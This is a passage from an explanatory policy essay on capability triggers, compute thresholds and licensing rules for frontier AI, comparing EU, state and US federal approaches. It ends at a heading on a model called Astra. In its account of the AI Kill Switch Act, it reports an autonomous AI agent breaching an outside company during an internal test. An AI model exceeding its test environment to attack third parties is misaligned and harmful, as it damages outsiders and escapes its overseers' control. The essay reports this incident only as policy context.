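# Designing capability triggers and licensing rules for frontier AI

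## What a capability trigger is and where the law stands

A capability trigger is a legal rule that increases an AI developer's duties when its model can do specified dangerous things. Such rules concern frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems of their time. Suppose a company tests a newly trained frontier model and finds that it can break into a test network, move from machine to machine and copy what it finds, all without human help. The company's previous model could not do this, and customers are waiting for the new one. The law has to settle whether the company may sell the model as planned, whether it must report the result to anyone, whether an official may stop the sale, and whether the company's own staff may keep using the model in the meantime.

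Something close to this happened in April 2026, when Anthropic, a leading American developer, restricted the release of a model called Mythos that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems by itself. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that an administration that had opposed AI regulation since taking office then began to consider reviewing the most capable models before release. The administration was improvising, whereas a trigger sets the condition and the consequence ahead of time.

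### The parts of a trigger

A trigger is a condition that brings a legal duty or an official power into force once a model or a company meets it. Many triggers contain a threshold, a number to compare a measurement against. On a road with a limit of 30 miles an hour, the threshold is 30. Speed is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what lawmakers care about, in this case people getting hurt. The usual proxy in AI law is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The FRONTIER Act, the main frontier AI bill in the US Congress, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

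A capability trigger can bring several kinds of legal measure into force, each of which has an example in the food trade. A licence is permission that a business must obtain before it may lawfully begin or continue an activity, such as selling alcohol in a bar. Registration only requires the business to file information before it acts, and the authority does not have to approve. A new café in England, for example, registers with the local council, which cannot refuse. A disclosure duty requires the business to publish information, as on a nutrition label, or report it to an authority. An emergency order lets an official suspend or restrict an activity at once, before a full hearing, as when an inspector shuts a filthy kitchen.

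Licensing, registration and disclosure can involve similar paperwork, but only licensing requires the company to wait for the authority's reply before it proceeds.

A staged regime combines several triggers, and a developer's duties increase with each one it meets. Driving rules often work like this. A learner must drive with a supervisor, a qualified driver can drive alone, and driving a lorry requires another test.

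Each trigger has to specify what someone measures, who decides whether the condition holds, and what follows if it does. The FRONTIER Act contains two triggers that differ on all three. The developer can do the counting for the 10^26 threshold, and the consequence of crossing it is mainly disclosure. A company over the threshold must publish a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments no later than the day it deploys the model. It must also report serious safety incidents. The other trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk", which no instrument measures. The Secretary of Commerce decides whether such a risk exists, and may then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use.

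The company in the opening case would have to publish the report whether or not its model could attack anything, because the compute trigger does not depend on the model's capabilities. Only the emergency power depends on what the model might do.

### Why legislators want steps, and what the steps cost

The case for a staged regime rests partly on the idea that danger rises with capability. A single set of duties would be either too light for a model that can disable a power grid or too heavy for one that can only draft letters. Legislators are also writing rules before they know which dangerous abilities will appear, or when, so they write demanding duties that do not apply until there is evidence of those abilities.

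The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into tiers by training compute, revenue and spending on AI, according to the summary from Trahan's office. Capability matters mostly through the bill's definitions of risk. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the bill as setting obligations according to what a system can do, which reflects its aim more than how it works.

Staged rules depend more on clear triggers than flat rules do, though. A flat rule with vague boundaries still binds the companies that clearly fall within it. If the trigger for the top step of a staged regime is vague, the heaviest duties may never come into force, or may do so whenever an official would like them to. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable, material risk" that a model "materially contributes" to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage,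 in a single incident of certain kinds. It defines "imminent" as "present or impending". One Secretary could read those words narrowly and do nothing about the network-attacking model until somebody had a target in mind, while another could read them broadly and suspend it on the day the test results came in.

A July 2026 bill shows how easily a law's wording can miss the incidents it is meant to cover. The AI Kill Switch Act would require certain companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill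 Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), and only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside an internal test, with a model OpenAI had not released. One could argue that an attack on a real company falls outside any test, but it is harder to argue that OpenAI was offering an unreleased model to others.

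### The map in December 2026

The European Union and three US states have enacted rules for frontier models. The US federal government runs a voluntary process, and members of Congress have introduced bills. The table's account of the enacted laws is based on a CSIS comparison that runs to June 2026.

| Regime | Status | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice for general-purpose models | In force | Lower compute threshold than the American laws, plus a power to designate smaller models; wider list of risks, including large-scale manipulation and rights violations; incident deadlines that vary with severity |
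| California S.B. 53 | Signed September 2025 | Published safety framework; incident deadlines that vary with severity; developer discloses whether it used an outside auditor |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours; developer discloses whether it used an outside auditor |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Approved 2026 | Similar to the other two states, with compulsory outside evaluation |
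| US federal executive | Voluntary | Government access to models before release; accord on internal and external auditors |
| US Congress | Nothing enacted | FRONTIER Act, AI Kill Switch Act, Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and others |

CSIS found four duties that recur across the nine frameworks it compared, which included unsuccessful bills and industry commitments as well as laws. Developers write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess what dangerous things a model can do, and take measures against them. None of these duties requires developers to get permission. The American laws and bills mostly cover companies based on training compute, computing cost or revenue, rather than on whether a model has a dangerous ability. The company with the network-attacking model would therefore come under the California law through its size. The model's new ability would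 matter through the company's own risk assessment and the steps its own framework required next.

The state laws are less demanding than the proposals they grew out of. California's earlier bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Legislators in California and New York included mandatory outside audits in their later bills and then removed them, while Illinois kept them. CSIS interprets the record as showing that moderate bills win, which fits the evidence to June. It also reported that the kill switch had lost support, but Lieu and Moran introduced their bill the next month, and by December a shutdown capability was again among the ideas in Congress.

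At the federal level, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that lets companies give the government access to their models before release. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the reviews as voluntary. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. In September the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on having internal and external auditors assess safety. The government has also used compulsion. On 12 June, for example, it issued an export control directive that cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Still, no federal statute would have required the company in the opening case to show its model to anyone.

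### Congress before and after the midterms

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. They split the draft and introduced its safety provisions as a separate bill on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the same day.

The bill seems to have gone no further. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, was pressing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). On 16 September, *No AI regulation until next year* (Mark, 2026) reported that the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, would not commit to a date for a vote and said it might not come until the next year. A day later, Obernolte told an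 industry conference that he hoped for a hearing in November, with a floor vote possible in December.

There is no sign that the November hearing took place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) covers the bill's progress that month and reports a rewrite but no hearing. Broadband Breakfast's fairly detailed 26 November account of the bill's position does not mention one either. Press silence is weaker evidence than a committee calendar, but a first hearing on the leading frontier AI bill would have been news.

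Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November's election, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and take control in January. AI was part of the reason. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of the pending bills, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. Trump can still veto bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and all the Democrats voted to override, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Any bill the outgoing Congress has not passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

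The election also led to a proposed rewrite of the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Overriding state law with federal law in this way is called preemption. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would preempt weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the new version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. It also reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The full text had not appeared by the end of November.

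A federal floor of this kind raises the question of who decides whether a state law is "more protective" (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December at which Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued for one national standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected to the three-year freeze on state laws in the original draft, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

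On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas could become law. The leading ideas were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules. Lawmakers had not agreed on federal preemption of state laws, or even on whether to create a new Senate committee on AI. States may well act first. Democrats flipped six governorships in November and took full control of six more state governments, and Utah lawmaker Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would require published safety protocols and incident reports.

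Views on regulating frontier AI fall roughly into four camps. Supporters of licensing want developers to obtain permission before they train or release a dangerous model, a position OpenAI took in 2023. Supporters of disclosure with audits would let developers proceed but have outsiders check their work, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a policy group, wants this for every frontier developer. Supporters of voluntary measures, including Trump, would leave companies to what he calls "self-policing". The last camp wants a halt. Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, and a new group called Irreplaceable is campaigning to stop all frontier development.

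The camps overlap. According to Crowell & Moring, the Sanders bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks. If that agency then had the power to approve or refuse each new model, licensing would replace the pause.

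## Choosing what the trigger measures

Licensing and disclosure rules both need a way to pick out the models or companies they apply to. Nobody can measure risk directly, so lawmakers have to choose a proxy, and proxies closer to the risk tend to be harder to measure. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) points out that training compute is two steps away from risk, because it is a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for risk.

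Four measures have serious backing: training compute, results on tests for dangerous abilities, the developer's revenue or spending, and how a model compares with the best ones available. For each measure, a lawmaker would want to know whether the developer can determine its value before training ends, whether an outsider can check that value, whether it rises with the danger, and how a company might evade it.

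| Measure | Known before training ends? | Can an outsider check it? | Does it track danger? | How a company might dodge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the training plan | Partly, from chip or cloud records | Roughly, and less well than it used to | Count narrowly, or gain ability by other means |
| Tested capability | Mostly not | Yes, with access to the model | Best of the four, if the tests are good | Avoid running the tests |
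| Revenue or spending | Yes | Yes, from company accounts | Weakly | Split the company, or relabel the spending |
| Position relative to the best models | No, because it depends on rivals | Yes, after release | Well for general ability, badly for specialised models | Pick flattering or unflattering benchmarks |

When a measure can be known limits which duties it can trigger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers can estimate compute before training because they have to budget for it. They learn what the model can do only once they have built it, and how many people use it only after release. A rule on handling training data is therefore of little use if it depends on the number of users, because the company finds out too late that the rule applied.

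### The compute sum

The calculation behind a compute threshold is short. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a small piece of text, often part of a word. For every token in its training data, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and roughly four more to work out how each parameter should change. This gives a standard approximation:

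training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many large models use only some of their parameters on any one token, so the sum takes the active ones. Suppose the company in the opening case built its network-attacking model with 400 billion active parameters and trained it on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

A company might initially train a model using 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly ten times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 4% short of California's 10^26. The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as coding problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. If this takes another 10^25 operations, the total comes to 1.06 × 10^26, which is over California's threshold. The later training counts under California's S.B. 53 because the law's definition of a frontier model includes the compute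 for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

An extra 10^25 would not be excessive for a model of this size. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites industry observers who put training after the initial run at 10% to 20% of the total, compared with an earlier assumption of about 1%. At 20%, the model in the example would reach 1.2 × 10^26.

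An outsider can estimate the same figure by counting chips. If the company used 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and kept them about 40% busy, they would together perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second and finish the initial run in about 56 days. The model would pass the EU's threshold on the sixth day. After the initial run, a little more than two extra days at the same rate would take it past California's.

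EU developers may use either method if they keep records of how they made the estimate, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. They must also notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold. In the example, the office would hear about the model about five weeks before training ended, which is earlier than any test of the finished model could allow.

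The multiplication is easy, but people disagree about what to count. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, there is no agreed standard, and most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long initial stage on a huge body of text. The EU counts every activity meant to improve the model's abilities before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is material that one model produces for training another. The European Commission (2025) devotes an annex of its guidelines to training compute.

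Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases. A training run may crash and restart from a saved copy, leaving it unclear whether to count the lost work. A new technique may use a lot of compute and improve nothing. A model that keeps learning after release has no obvious end to its training. Two states could adopt the same threshold but answer these questions differently, and so disagree about whether the same model exceeds it. For the model in the example, a 5% error would be enough to change the result.

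### What compute misses

Lawmakers had good reasons to choose compute. Models improved as developers used more of it, and very large training runs were so expensive that a high threshold spared universities and small companies. The threshold of 10^26 operations was also meant to sit above existing models. Bullock and colleagues report that developers trained the most capable models of 2024 with at most 5 × 10^25 operations, so a model above 10^26 would have been a considerable step beyond anything people had studied.

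Even then, the number was a poor guide to particular dangers. More compute lowers a model's overall error rate fairly smoothly, but specific abilities can appear in jumps. *The role of compute thresholds* cites GPT-3, an OpenAI language model whose early versions could barely do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance rose sharply. Some researchers think such jumps come from how people score the tests. Either way, Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research showed that models became especially likely to cause a catastrophe at 10^26 operations.

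The link between training compute and ability has since weakened. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Such models do better with more computing time per question, and training compute does not include that time. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that S.B. 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

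*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in a model that tries many answers or reasons for longer. None of the three compute regimes that Ansari compares (the EU's, the revoked US executive order of 2023 and Britain's emerging voluntary approach) bases any duty on run-time compute.

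Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how developers train their models, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released about six months earlier. A regulator ranking the two by training compute would have treated the weaker model as the greater concern. Epoch did not expect this to become the pattern, and titled its analysis *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. This is evidence against relying on compute to rank individual models, but weaker evidence that capability no longer rises with compute over the long run.

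Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, causes a different problem because it transfers much of the large model's ability for far less compute. Suppose the company distils its network attacker into a model with 20 billion active parameters, using 10 trillion tokens generated by the large model. Training the small model takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Generating the tokens takes about 8 × 10^24 more, at two operations per large-model parameter for each token. Even if a regulator counts both, the total is about 9.2 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold. The small model may be nearly as good at breaking into networks, and it is much cheaper to run.

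### Measuring ability, alone or against rivals

A trigger can measure what the model can do directly. New training methods do not make such a trigger obsolete, and an outside tester with access to the model can repeat the developer's tests. But tests that people can trust are hard to make, and the results generally come after training. Bullock and colleagues conclude that a capability measure can support rules on release but is awkward for rules on development.

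Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a more serious problem. If a company takes on new duties whenever it finds a dangerous ability, it has a reason not to look for one. The company in the opening case knows that its model can attack a network only because it ran the test. A rule that applied only to companies with such results would have exempted a competitor that had an identical model but hadn't run the test. At present, governments and the public learn most of what they know about dangerous abilities from developers, so a rule that discouraged testing could leave everyone knowing less about them.

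A relative measure avoids having to list the dangerous abilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best across a broad set of benchmarks. This definition adjusts as the technology improves, so nobody has to pick a new number each year. But it also makes a company's legal position depend on what its rivals do, which the company cannot know when it plans a training run.

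The number of models that qualify also depends on the pace of the field, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. Few models will beat the best scores of a year ago if progress slows, and many will if it speeds up, whether or not they are dangerous. A general benchmark can also miss a specialised model. A model trained on biological data might fail a law exam and still help someone design a pathogen. The 2023 executive order addressed this by setting a much lower compute threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

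### How the EU joins the measures

The EU combines a relative standard, a compute threshold and a list of other evidence. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer, if it has "high-impact capabilities". These are capabilities that "match or exceed" those shown by the most advanced general-purpose models, according to the definition quoted in *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, a note by the law firm Paul Weiss. The legal standard is therefore based on ability, and it rises as the best models improve.

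The number serves as evidence of that ability. Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act (2024), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. This presumption is rebuttable, meaning that it holds unless the affected party proves otherwise. The company with the network-attacking model would start out under the heavier rules and would have to argue that they shouldn't apply.

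A model below 10^25 can qualify as well. The Commission may designate one, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act (2024) gives the criteria that the Commission must take into account:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or related figures such as cost, time and energy
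- the kinds of input and output that the model handles
- results on benchmarks and capability evaluations
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The presumption doesn't cover the distilled model from the earlier example, which used 9.2 × 10^24 operations, but the Commission could still designate it based on its test results. According to *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), the California and New York laws, which use a threshold of 10^26 operations, give officials no explicit power to bring in a smaller model this way.

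The lower threshold also covers many more models. Sexton, citing Epoch, counts at least 30 above 10^25 by June 2025 and only a handful above 10^26. This matters less than it would if the threshold were final, because a European developer can contest the presumption it creates.

In practice, the compute threshold may decide how a model is classified more often than the law's wording suggests. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that the AI Office has limited staff and cannot examine every general-purpose model for high-impact capabilities. A clear cutoff helps it choose which models to examine. The flexible criteria would then be a fallback that officials seldom have time to use, and the law would have the weaknesses of compute that it was designed to avoid. The Commission seems to consider the threshold more pressing than the criteria. LexisNexis' *EU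 Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that put a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria.

The EU also uses a lower compute threshold to decide which models count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets it at 10^23 operations for models that generate language, or that generate images or video from text, and describes that amount as typical for a model with a billion parameters. By the earlier calculation, such a model would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that a model above the threshold, such as one for weather forecasting, can still fall outside the rules if it lacks general abilities.

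### Regulating the company

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar at Yale, would tie the trigger to the company. Their illustrative wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They leave open how strict the resulting duties should be.

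Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies. Regulators can approve drugs product by product because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become risky overnight because of something that happens elsewhere in the bank, so US financial law regulates many institutions as institutions. At an AI developer, a spy on the staff may steal a valuable training method, two models that are safe separately may be dangerous together, or someone may quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to review releases. Rules about models would not cover these risks because none of them is a property of one model.

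Rules that apply to companies rather than to each new model also avoid the need to define "new", which is hard because developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that covered companies report at regular intervals on any major new abilities they have found, and report big decisions in between, whether or not they call the result a new model.

One objection is that a developer could divide its spending among several legal entities to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with only five to ten US firms at the frontier, such a split would be easy to notice. Their reply seems right about splitting a company but is less convincing about relabelling expenses, because a conglomerate that uses the same chips for advertising and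 model research has some freedom to choose which budget they belong to.

A second objection concerns small developers. Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic company thresholds such as headcount, because a fairly small company, such as China's DeepSeek, can build an influential model, while a giant in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. A threshold for AI spending excludes the giant, since its other business does not count, but still misses the efficient small developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that company-based rules would be inadequate by themselves if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they say they have no very good answer for that case.

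A spending trigger also can't detect changes in what a model can do. A company that spends $2 billion a year is covered both before and after its model gains the ability to attack networks. Regulators can use spending to decide which companies to watch, but if duties are to increase with the danger, some other part of the regime must depend on what the models can do.

California's S.B. 53 combines a measure of the model (training compute) with a measure of the company (revenue). Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". Only large frontier developers must write and publish a safety framework. The others have lighter duties, which include reporting critical safety incidents.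 The revenue test protects companies that might struggle with the paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with billions from investors and no product on sale could train the most capable model in the world and still have only the lighter duties.

### Staying just below the line

Any sharp threshold gives companies near it a reason to stay under. Under French employment law, for example, a firm that reaches 50 employees takes on additional duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found an unusual number of French firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. Later researchers have questioned how many of those firms stayed small and how many under-reported their staff.

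Ball and Ramakrishnan expect AI companies to exploit the unsettled rules for counting compute, although they argue from incentives and do not cite a developer that has done it. Ansari, drawing on earlier work, lists ways to gain ability without crossing a training threshold: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, expand an existing model, or use more compute at run time. A developer may have good commercial reasons for any of these, so a regulator would find it hard to prove that the developer was trying to avoid the threshold.

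The French comparison probably exaggerates the risk that leading developers will stay just below the threshold. A firm can do well with 49 employees, but a developer competing to have the best model would lose a great deal by stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 while its rivals went ten times higher. The temptation is stronger for companies a little behind, whose plans would put them near the threshold anyway. It also grows with the burden that crossing the threshold brings. Few developers would redesign a training run to avoid publishing a report, but many might to avoid waiting months for a licence.

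Self-assessment makes avoidance easier. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let each regulated organisation decide whether the rule applied to it, and many concluded that it did not. Compute triggers are vulnerable to this because the developer holds most of the evidence. A cloud provider can confirm how many chips a customer rented, but a developer with its own data centre has no such provider to confirm its usage.

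### When to use a filter and then a test

*The role of compute thresholds*, the California report and Ansari broadly agree that compute is useful for deciding which models to examine but should not be the only basis for judging how dangerous they are. A law can use a measure that is easy to obtain early to select models, then require a capability test for every model selected. The heavier duties then depend on the test results.

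This arrangement also removes much of developers' incentive to stay ignorant of what their models can do, because any developer over the filter has to run the test. A developer may still run the test badly, but a regulator can notice that more easily than a failure to run a test that was never required.

The filter can be set fairly low if it leads only to a test. Covering a harmless model then takes some of its developer's time and money, while missing a dangerous one may do far more harm. A low filter makes less sense if testing is very expensive or if a licence requirement follows automatically. Brundage and colleagues warn that small start-ups might abandon products because they could not manage even a basic audit.

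Whether a law joins two measures with "or" or "and" can matter as much as the numbers. Bullock and colleagues trace this through the drafts of S.B. 1047. The May 2024 version covered models above 10^26 operations *or* models that performed as well as a 2024 model of that size, so it would have reached newer models that matched that performance with less compute. The final version covered models above 10^26 operations *and* above $100 million in training cost, so it would have stopped covering large models as compute became cheaper. The choice should depend on whether lawmakers worry more about covering too little or too much, since "or" covers more models than "and".

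There is a good case for a filter that applies when either compute or AI spending exceeds a threshold. The spending measure would bring in o1-mini and the distilled network attacker, because their developers are large even though the models are small. The compute measure would bring in a newcomer with one very large training run and a modest budget for everything else. A small company with an efficient and dangerous model would still fall below both thresholds, which is the best argument for keeping a designation power like the EU's, or a separate low threshold for specialised models such as those trained on biological data.

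Some rules do not need both stages. If the only duty is to publish a safety framework, a compute or revenue threshold is probably enough, since covering the wrong company does little harm. A test is worth adding when the duty is more burdensome, such as delaying a release. For duties that have to apply during training, such as protecting a half-finished model from theft, a test at the end comes too late. Those duties have to be triggered by the filter or by tests that the developer runs at intervals during training.

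## Turning a dangerous capability into a test

If a model's capabilities determine whether heavier duties apply, someone has to write a test for those capabilities. Legislators usually start with a harm they fear, such as criminals using a model to shut down a hospital, but a tester needs a specific task for the model, a way to score it, and a score that counts as dangerous.

### From a feared harm to a pass mark

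For the network-attacking model in the opening case, the steps might look like this:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat scenario | A gang with little technical skill uses the model to enter a hospital's network and lock its records |
| Ability the scenario requires | The model can take an intrusion from a first foothold to the main database without expert help |
| Task that shows the ability | An attack on a simulated company network |
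| Score and pass mark | The share of runs that reach the database, with 50% counting as dangerous |
| Margin for error | The range of true success rates that would fit the results |
| Rule for doubtful results | What the developer must do if that range includes 50% |

Something can go wrong at every step. For example, the scenario involves a gang, but the task tests a model working alone. A model that fails by itself might still be very useful to a gang with one competent member. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary on the company's safety policy, makes this criticism of OpenAI's levels for cyberattacks, because the definition refers to "automating" attacks and AI could greatly help human attackers before it automates their work.

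OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fairly complete example of this process. OpenAI gives a danger formal thresholds only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the ability to severe harm, a way to measure the ability, and a realistic scenario in which the harm is severe. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself met the criteria, but political persuasion did not. OpenAI keeps nuclear weapons on a separate research list, partly because nobody can study their development fully without classified information.

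The second criterion, measurability, excludes some dangers that the law covers. The EU's rules cover large-scale manipulation, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with European and Californian law, has no capability levels for it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. For now, a law that relied only on capability tests would have no test to apply to manipulation.

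For dangers that have thresholds, OpenAI runs automated tests and decides beforehand what score would suggest that a model may have reached one. A high score can lead to slower and more expensive work, such as attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluations. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, then considers all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, so the final decision is a judgement and doesn't depend on test scores alone.

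### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, while a risk threshold is based on how much harm to expect from it. That harm also depends on who can use the model, what they want, and what obstacles they face.

Suppose 200 criminals a year would try to attack a hospital with the model, each attempt would have a 30% chance of success, and a successful attack would cost $10 million on average:

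200 × 0.3 × $10 million = $600 million a year

If the developer adds safeguards that block 95% of the attempts, ten remain and the expected cost falls to $30 million. That puts the model below a risk threshold of $100 million a year, which it exceeds without the safeguards. The safeguards don't affect whether the model crosses a capability threshold, because its ability to attack a network has not changed.

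In this calculation, the number of attackers, the harm from an attack and the effect of the safeguards are mostly guesswork, and a regulator would get many of the guesses from the developer. A laboratory test can measure only the success rate, which is a good reason to base a trigger on capability. Company frameworks use a capability threshold first, to determine which safeguards the developer needs. They then use a risk threshold, and the developer judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

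The link between a defined harm and a capability level is looser than it appears. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The financial figures differ by a factor of hundreds, yet both documents describe the top capability level for cyberattacks in almost the same words. If OpenAI had calculated that level from the harm, the two descriptions would probably differ.

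### What the levels mean

OpenAI has two capability levels. A model at High significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards before deploying it. A model at Critical creates a new kind of danger without a ready precedent, and needs safeguards during development as well, whether or not OpenAI intends to release it.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack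 on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. Hardened systems are those that their owners have taken particular care to protect.

For biological and chemical weapons, the levels separate known threats from new ones. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it meaningfully helps a novice (someone with basic technical training) create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. Anthropic similarly separates its CB-1 level, for known chemical and biological weapons, from CB-2, for new ones.

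The distinction makes sense because governments may already have vaccines, detectors or controls on ingredients for a known weapon. It also makes the upper level much harder to test. Experts know how people make an existing pathogen, so they can write questions about the process and mark the answers. OpenAI does this for five stages, from the initial idea to releasing the pathogen. Testers have no correct answers for a weapon that does not exist yet, and they should not build the weapon to check whether the model was right. They have to rely on tests of related abilities, such as designing harmless molecules, and on expert opinion.

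OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices by comparing it with what they could have done with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, a trigger that uses it is based on the total improvement since then. If testers instead compared each new model with those already on sale, a series of small improvements could produce a very dangerous model without any of them looking significant.

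### How Astra reached Critical

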